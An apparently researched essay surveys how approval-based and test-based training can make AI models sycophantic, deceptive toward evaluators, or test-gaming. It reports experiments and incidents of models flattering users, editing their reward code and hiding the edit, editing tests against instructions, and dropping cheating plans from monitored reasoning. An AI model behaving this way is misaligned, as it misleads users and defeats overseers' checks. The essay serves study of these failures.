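One objection is that honesty may be easier for a network to learn than deception, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie. In the *Appendices*, Cotra accepts that this could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but expects the difference in reward to be significant. People also find lying hard, but undercover agents do it because their lives depend on it. The disagreement is partly about how much more reward raters give to pleasing answers than to honest ones, which researchers can estimate.

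A related objection is that a model might learn its morals early, as children do. Adults easily catch small children who steal, and most of those children grow up to be people who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Cotra replies that early training could just as easily instil other attitudes that happened to earn reward, such as curiosity, and that a pretrained model is not like an impressionable child. Brown and Young's maze agents give the objection some support, because they kept early preferences through a second stage of training.

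The hiring analogy is also flawed, because applicants arrive with their motives already formed, whereas training forms a model's motives, and developers can examine the model along the way. Training is therefore more like bringing up a child than interviewing adults. This flaw weakens the 2022 argument less, because developers would still reward some of the wrong things.

Cotra may also overestimate how much raters' mistakes would shape the model as a whole. Raters almost never reward a model for hurting people or making them miserable, so training might produce one of Mallen and Shlegeris's "kludges", a mix of motives that is mostly a motive to help people, with some tendency to flatter them. Current assistants resemble that mix more than they resemble Alex.

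Cotra wrote in 2022 that models could not yet play the training game because they lacked the necessary creativity and awareness of their situation. That has begun to change. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Early evidence of sycophancy

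Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants on four kinds of writing task and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, the researchers analyzed a large set of human comparisons between answers and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction of a misconception 95% of the time.

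Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether rewarding flattery leads to worse behavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks designed to reward dishonesty. It earned reward for echoing users' political views, then for praising poor work, then for altering a checklist to hide unfinished tasks. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not been trained to edit. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

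The best-known case outside a laboratory began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a more specific second statement, reported in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

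Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in comparison tests liked it, and OpenAI released it. Users' immediate approval therefore influenced both the training and the check that should have caught the problem. The episode was not a controlled experiment, so it does not show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

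### Newer measurements

Agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim that it should have corrected or qualified. They applied this idea to three collections of human judgments to measure how often people preferred the more validating of two answers.

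The preference for validating answers was weaker than is usually assumed. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was also justified, because people favoured agreement with true claims.

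Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ greatly in the cases that matter most, which the averages do not show. When a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Whether the reward favours approval over goodness therefore depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement, even when it is deserved, could teach a model to associate agreeing with reward in general. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the analysis of DPO by Moya and colleagues, training on accurate labels still put weight on a feature that was only correlated with quality.

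AI graders can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that would lead an AI judge to favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps with rubrics that either emphasised or played down these values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the rubric emphasised them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the bias depends on the particular values and how the rubric describes them. Warmth seems to be one of the values that cause it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Nature*, April 2026, cited in *Pander Score*, 2026) found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

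Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations where people asked Claude for guidance on spirituality and 25% of those on relationships, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The general rate was lower. On both topics, there is rarely an answer that a grader could check. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, which followed in June, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

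Short tests can make models look more resistant to pressure than they are. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI play a user who is sure of something false and never gives in. The AI argued with each model for up to 25 turns, adapting each new argument to the model's last reply. The user's belief was a factual error in 100 conversations and a stereotype about a group of people in another 100. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the user's belief as a general truth in its own voice.

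| Model | Collapsed on factual errors by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Collapsed on stereotypes by turn 25 | Reasoning still held the correct fact at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% | Reasoning not visible |

The figures for factual errors include the 2–8% of questions on which a model failed to state the correct fact even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also played the user and judged the replies, which could have biased its own result. A human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users argue this well or for this long, and the user's persistence affected the results. When a fixed script replaced the adaptive user, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in only 20% of conversations by turn 5.

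### Goal or habit

A model that flatters users may have approval as its goal, or it may just have a habit of agreeing that certain cues trigger. Either kind of model would agree with a user who wants agreement. If the user would rather hear criticism, a model that seeks approval would criticise, while one with the habit would still agree.

Tang and colleagues take their results to suggest that the model chooses to please the user. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and held out until turn 12. In its reasoning on that turn, it identified agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its reply agreed and left the correction out. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the concession, but the model may have conceded out of habit rather than to please the user, just as a smoker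 can light a cigarette out of habit while thinking about cancer.

The effect of emotion is easier to explain by supposing that the model has a goal. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of flawed logical appeals and 21.6% of plain contradictions. A model that cares how the user feels would respond this way, but so would one that had learned to be soothing in response to emotional language.

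Other results fit a collection of habits better than a concept of approval. A user who believes a stereotype would presumably enjoy agreement as much as one who is wrong about traffic lights, yet every commercial model resisted stereotypes more than factual errors. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because developers specifically train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't train them in the same way to hold on to a fact.

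Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar when they gave 14 models information about the user. A profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long impersonal text slightly lowered it. The profile's effect fits a model that tries to please a particular user, but someone else's conversation should have had little effect on such a model.

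In Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5, "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or dismissive, became slightly more common as sycophancy fell. Training may have reduced a general tendency to agree instead of teaching the model when agreement is right.

Current models probably have many learned tendencies to agree rather than a single overriding goal of approval. The experiment by Denison and colleagues does little to change this conclusion. Their model went beyond anything it had learned about flattery, but editing the reward code pleases no user, so the behaviour looks more like pursuit of reward than pursuit of approval. A clearer test would be to tell models which users dislike agreement and check whether the flattery stops.

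### How people come to care about more than approval

Parents teach children right and wrong partly by praise and blame, and many children grow up to care about more than praise. Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people want to be praiseworthy as well as praised. Someone credited with another person's work, for example, may get little joy from the credit. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people pick up the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them. If approval can teach people to value honesty for its own sake, it might teach a model to do the same.

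Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, has a theory of how approval works as a reward in people and why this may not carry over to AI. In this theory, the brain has an innate reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. One part of it, which Byrnes calls "approval reward", is most active when we interact with someone who is paying attention to us. We feel good if that person seems pleased and bad if they seem displeased. The response then spreads to situations in which we only imagine what they would think.

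Unlike actual approval, imagined approval can affect people without a witness, because their reward function responds to their own thoughts. Someone who plans a theft and pictures a friend's reaction feels bad at once, even if the friend will never know. Someone who saves for a car feels proud months before buying it. Byrnes thinks this is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching, and why the desires they endorse are largely the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

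Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner presses a reward button when they notice it following a rule. The robot would learn something closer to wanting to be noticed following rules, and would break them if it could do so unseen. Almost all reward functions in the research literature work this way, because they depend on outward behaviour and its results. Byrnes therefore expects AI agents built around RL to have no approval reward unless programmers deliberately include it. Nobody yet knows how to do that, because the details of the human mechanism are still unclear and an AI doesn't grow up at human speed in a human society.

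Byrnes is less definite about language models. They show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people, which Byrnes attributes to their imitation of human writing. Optimists see this as a reason for hope, while pessimists expect the behaviour to break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to have a different design, and partly for that reason takes no side. But the account implies that rewarding a language model for pleasing its raters does not give it a conscience. Any concern it has for honesty when nobody is checking would have to come from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

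The neuroscience is speculative, and Byrnes describes the brain circuits as hypothetical. Psychologists also disagree about how much of our moral motivation is innate. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the view that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. Approval reward is a broader social drive, so it could exist even if Heyes is right. But the more of our respect for norms comes from culture, the less reason there is to think an AI would need a copy of a particular brain circuit to acquire it.

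Even an AI with a faithful copy of the human approval reward would not necessarily be good. Byrnes himself says that approval reward leads people to seek status and avoid blame, and that it can make nearly everyone in a society proud to uphold a norm, whatever the norm is. A slave trader in 1750, for example, may well have imagined that the people he admired approved of him.

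## Looking correct and being correct

Flattery works on graders who like to be agreed with. A grader who wants only the right answer poses a different problem, because they can reward only what they believe is right. A model that answers questions for such a grader could learn either of two aims:

- *Being correct* means reporting what the model itself takes to be true.
- *Looking correct* means reporting what the evaluator will take to be true.

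Being correct here means honestly reporting what the model believes, even if the belief is wrong. A model that aims to be correct and one that aims to look correct give the same answer wherever the evaluator can check it. Their answers differ when, for example, the reviewer who always overlooks invoices with two tax rates asks whether the new code handles every invoice. The first model loses reward by admitting that the code fails on invoices with two rates, while the second says that the code works.

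### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem with a thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owners to follow, but they can watch the room through a camera. Inside the AI, a predictor forecasts what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. The owners judge some of these forecasts, another network learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose forecast that network rates highest.

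That video might come from a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a fake. To forecast such a video accurately, the predictor must represent what happens to the camera. The owners want that information, so they add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The owners can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so they pick simple cases in which any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these questions correctly. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal model of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

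| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Owners' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a poor fake, and the owners fail to notice | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | Yes | None, since the owners leave such cases out |

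When the diamond visibly stays or goes, both reporters get the same score, so the training data favours neither. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside, because the tie is enough to worry them. If training produces the human simulator, the owners still have an AI that gains by fooling the camera.

The report makes the difference precise by supposing that the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The owners' net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts its position into the owners' terms. The human simulator instead feeds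 the video into the owners' net and reads off the result.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews entries to a contest for solutions, describes a way to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. It uses two worlds with identical camera images. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so one strategy rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. A sensitive reporter isn't necessarily honest, though, because its answers could differ between the two worlds for some irrelevant reason.

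### Better labels and simpler reporters

Taking labels from someone who knows more than the observer is only a partial remedy. The owners could let a trusted colleague run the vault, try to fool the observers and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the colleague exploits number 9. A reporter that simulates an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 gets the question wrong, because that observer would notice nothing. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

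AI assistants could teach people more science so that people can label more kinds of attacks. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the assistants can produce. In the worst case, the reporter can keep simulating a person however good the labels get.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the differences between evaluators. The method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good the oversight is each time, and in deployment asks for what an ideal evaluator would want. The model might learn from the trend of better evaluators coming closer to the truth, or it might just simulate the best evaluator from its training, as in the reply from *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

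Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and ours. But that mapping gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, even translating its answer to "How many people are in the room?" could be more complicated than simulating a human's answer. Penalising slow reporters is more promising, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that this would succeed with cleverly chosen training questions.

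"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a proposed training method if there is one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. The report therefore concludes only that no known method guarantees honest answers, and it says it is not obvious whether training would find the honest reporter or the human simulator. Both reporters look easier to learn with a language model than in the vault. The honest reporter may need little translation because many of the model's concepts are human ones, but the model has also had a great deal of practice at predicting what people would say, which is what the human simulator does.

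### How a scorer could learn the reader's beliefs

The introductory post *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that training would favour looking correct. It describes a hypothetical chatbot with three parts. The first proposes a text, the second predicts how the user will reply, and the third, the scorer, decides whether the text is good enough to send. A person rewards texts that seem honest, helpful and harmless, and the scorer learns to predict this reward from the second part's internal activity.

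Early in training, the scorer might only check whether the user is likely to say "great" or "amazing". With more training, it can learn something closer to honesty. People punish statements they can tell are false, so it helps the scorer to compare the text with what the chatbot represents as true. The chatbot probably makes this comparison already, because a false statement affects how the user replies. The scorer then only has to use the result.

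However, the chatbot probably also compares the text with its beliefs about what the user believes. This comparison is about as simple as the honesty comparison and predicts reward better. When a lie goes unnoticed, the reward is higher than the honesty comparison predicts, so training weakens the scorer's reliance on that comparison. Training also weakens this reliance when the user wrongly marks down a true statement. The scorer ends up favouring texts that the user will think are true, and may never have learned to favour honest ones.

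The size of the advantage depends on how well the chatbot can foresee the user's mistakes. Suppose the user rewards whatever they believe, and disagrees with the chatbot about 10 statements in 100. If the chatbot predicts the reward by comparing each statement with its own beliefs, it is right 90 times. If it uses the user's beliefs instead, it is right 100 times when it foresees all 10 disagreements and 94 times when it foresees 4. If it foresees none, its best guess about what the user believes is whatever it believes itself, so both methods make the same predictions and the reward doesn't teach it to look correct rather than be correct.

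The post assumes that the scorer starts from scratch, without a human-like prior, but acknowledges that current language models don't work this way. They have no separate scorer, and their reasoning starts out as a generalisation from human writing, which the post says probably explains much of why they are mostly nice. This undermines the claim that honesty might never be learned, because a language model can already be honest when RL begins.

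It doesn't affect the claim about reward. For language models, then, the argument shows that there is pressure away from honesty, but not that the models will end up dishonest. A strong prior can delay the effect, as in the earlier calculation that started from odds of 9 to 1. According to the post, the prior should matter less as developers use more RL.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

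In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the questions, one of two reward models gave the reward: a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, or a specific one based on people's judgments of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after RL. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten.

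| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | People's error rate, before and after RL | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

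The models' accuracy barely improved. After RL, they invented more convincing evidence from the story and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RL (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so laziness does not explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

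Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found flaws that weaken this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models never saw the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. The model being trained saw just the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer, so it could not learn to be right. In their reruns, it ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

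Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model with room for the longer text and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RL, where the original study had found no gain. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

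They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the specific reward model, and their criticism of the programming experiment is milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

The question-answering results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but together the two studies illustrate how much depends on what the grader can see. When the grader couldn't see the story, the reward could only teach the model to sound right, whereas correct answers received higher reward when the grader could see it.

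The original models may also not have concealed anything. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to write it on purpose, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. One possible reason is that their model often did not internally represent its answers as wrong, which would have left the detector nothing to find.

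### Weak teachers and strong students

To compare what a model knows with what its evaluator believes, researchers need a model that knows more than its evaluator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, created this situation at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out what it could achieve. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

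gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Rewarding GPT-4 during training for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. This task matters most for RLHF because developers train reward models to do it.

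The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, and when the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

Burns and colleagues warn that this may be too optimistic, because GPT-4 had learned from human writing to predict what people think and say, but had never learned to predict the mistakes of small models. Human errors may therefore be much easier for a strong model to copy.

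Later theory makes this warning more pressing. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. A reviewer who is wrong about 15% of invoices at random might teach a model more than one who is wrong about 10%, if all of the second reviewer's mistakes involve the same two tax rates. The model can easily learn those mistakes because they follow a simple rule, but it may filter out random mistakes, which follow no rule.

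Researchers disagree about what makes a student better than its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages extreme solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ties the student's expected gain to how far it disagrees with the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training for too long on a weak teacher's labels.

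If a student improves on its teacher partly by not fully fitting the teacher's labels, more training on the same labels can make it less honest. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning which labels to trust. It also notes that confidently wrong labels do far more damage when the student is given unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Longer training under a weak judge

The teacher's labels in these experiments were fixed in advance, but in RL the model can find answers that its judge wrongly accepts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training under a weak AI judge and a stronger one, both of which scored answers against written criteria. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model with the strong judge was still improving when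 training ended. The model with the weak judge earned reward first by learning real medical skills, and then increasingly by exploiting the judge's errors.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often the judge errs. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that the model can learn to trigger make its progress stall or collapse. Systematic errors on particular inputs that the model cannot learn to trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm.

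The review also reports that judges become less accurate as the models they judge improve. One judge that worked without a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. A model that gave only correct answers to the hardest problems would therefore have lost about half its reward. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, and researchers have not directly measured how the error rates change during RL.

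Developers may not be able to find such errors by reviewing the training data. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies RL with automatic checkers, proves that even a complete record of training may not be enough to determine which accepted answers were correct. The record contains only what the checker accepted, so developers need other evidence.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

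Knowledge of the evaluator is one source of other evidence. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it by video and sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that takes this reward at face value concludes that people want the hand in front of the ball. If it knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could correctly conclude that they value grasping.

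Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball". The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator cares about that feature. Feedback has the same form but uses the strengths that the evaluator believes in:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

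Suppose the evaluator values grasping the ball at 10 and breaking a nearby glass at −6, and the learner has to infer both values. In one video the hand misses the ball, but the evaluator believes it grasped the ball and gives 10. The learner can now infer the value of grasping, even though the hand missed. It can't yet infer the value of breaking the glass, because the evaluator has never believed a glass broke. In another video the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball and broke the glass, and gives 4. Since 4 − 10 = −6, the learner now has both values and can calculate the value of any combination of the two features.

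In general, the belief model must be "complete", meaning that any two sets of values that agree on all the feedback also agree on the true value of every possible behaviour. This holds if the combinations of features that the evaluator believes are present, across everything they observe, linearly span all the combinations that can occur. The evaluator's beliefs can be wrong every time, as long as they vary enough and the learner knows what they are. But if people never suspect a certain kind of harm, the learner cannot tell from their feedback how bad they would think it was.

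Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about, let alone an exact account of their beliefs, so Lang and Forré prove a weaker version. A rough belief model will do if it is complete and "covers" the true one, which means that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The work is theoretical and assumes that evaluators can give exact numerical feedback. The approach is still appealing because it uses knowledge of what people will believe, which a human simulator also relies on, to correct for their mistakes instead of repeating them.

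A related idea has worked in an experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine Claude agents at Anthropic. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Within five days, the agents found a method that recovered 97%.

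Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's initial prediction matches the teacher's label. It then combines each label with that prediction, giving the label less weight where the teacher seems unreliable, and trains the student on the corrected labels.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. This let them select methods by how well the predictions matched the correct labels, which developers could not do on questions that no human can answer. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks. The researchers also tried the method that models the teacher's errors on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but it improved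 the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute the small gain to a weak signal from the model's own first impressions, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those impressions would help.

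## Passing the tests and doing the task

A confident explanation can mislead a human reviewer but not a program that compares an invoice total with a known answer. Automatic tests like this are also practical to run on millions of attempts. But they check only the cases that someone thought to include, and the reward in training depends only on those checks. A model trained this way could learn to aim either at doing the task or at passing the tests.

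The US standards agency NIST points out that running code gives an agent a very flexible way to act on its environment, so it can complete a scored task in many ways the designers never intended. Some agents have altered the tests or found an existing answer. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught some searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions.

### What a test set leaves out

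The faulty invoice program calculates tax on the full price instead of the discounted price. For a $100 order with a 20% discount and 10% tax, it charges $90 instead of $88. If developers test a repair on this order alone, a program that just subtracts $2 from the old total would pass. On a $200 order with the same discount and tax rate, that program would charge $178 instead of $176.

Larger test sets catch more faults. The table compares this single order with the five sample invoices, which the model can read, and with a set that adds twenty hidden invoices of the same kinds.

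| Fault in the new program | One order | Five samples | Five samples and twenty hidden invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculates invoices with two tax rates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Stores the known totals and calculates nothing | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Miscalculates refunds | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Overwrites old invoices in the firm's archive | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Tests on the hidden invoices reveal the stored totals because the model cannot store answers it has never seen. The tests miss the faulty refunds because no hidden invoice is a refund, and they miss the damage to the archive because they compare only totals.

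If a fault affects a share f of all invoices and developers pick n test invoices at random, the chance that the tests miss it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − f)ⁿ

A fault that affects 2% of invoices escapes five tests 90% of the time and a hundred tests 13% of the time. These figures assume that whoever wrote the program did not know the tests. A program that stores all hundred answers passes every time and is wrong about almost all other invoices. RL makes this assumption less reliable even when the tests stay hidden, because the model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever happened to pass.

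Hidden tests are also a limited way to detect cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy and compared three detectors: hidden tests, an AI judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little to it. Developers could reward the judge's verdict instead, but a model could then learn to write code that looks correct to the judge.

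### Four explanations for the same cheat

Suppose that the assistant stores the five known totals. At least four explanations are possible:

- *A narrow trick.* The model has learned to store answers when it sees a short list of them. It has no wider aim that the trick serves.
- *An aim to pass tests.* The model looks for whatever makes tests pass, by any method it can find.
- *An aim to get reward.* The model is reward-seeking, so it cares about tests only when they determine the reward.
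- *Confusion.* The model wants to do what the user asked and thinks that the user asked for passing tests.

These explanations predict different behaviour once the situation changes:

| Change | Narrow trick | Aim to pass tests | Aim to get reward | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that a program with stored totals is useless to them | Probably still cheats | Still cheats | Stops if it expects the grader to penalise cheating | Stops |
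| The old trick no longer works, but another would | Does not cheat | Finds the other trick | Finds the other trick if tests determine the reward | Cheats only if the request is still unclear |
| The tests still run, but a careful reviewer decides the reward | Still cheats | Still cheats | Writes for the reviewer | Depends on the request |

A model that keeps gaming the tests after a clear instruction to stop is not confused about what the user wants. If it stops, the instruction may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or a model that seeks reward may have taken it as a hint about what the grader penalises. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by keeping the instruction the same and changing what the model believes about its grader.

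### Experiments from 2025

The reasoning that many models write before they act is one source of evidence about their motives. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had a second model read the reasoning of an OpenAI model during RL on coding tasks. The second model caught far more cheating this way than by reading actions alone, because the first model often wrote that it planned to get round the tests. When the researchers also penalised such thoughts, the model eventually learned to leave them out and kept cheating. A plan to cheat in a model's reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the absence of one shows little, especially after training that penalises such thoughts.

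METR reported in June 2025 that models from several developers, not only o3, had exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. The models disavowed such strategies when asked. This is evidence against confusion, but it does not distinguish among the other three explanations.

These observations came from tasks where a model could also have succeeded honestly, so somebody had to judge whether it had cheated in each case. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) instead made honest success impossible by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written requirements. In the invoice example, the requirements would ask for tax on the discounted price, but the test would check for a total of $90. The researchers told models to follow the requirements, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so a model that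 passed must have cheated.

GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks on large, realistic programs where a single expected value in the tests was wrong, but in only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of error. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

On large programs with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which they had been told not to do. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised particular tests. When Zhong and colleagues undid any test edits before scoring, Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell sharply. A model with a general aim to pass might have switched to another method, so Opus 4.1's behaviour looks more like a narrow trick. GPT-5's wider range of methods fits a general aim better, though the model could also have learned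 several narrow tricks.

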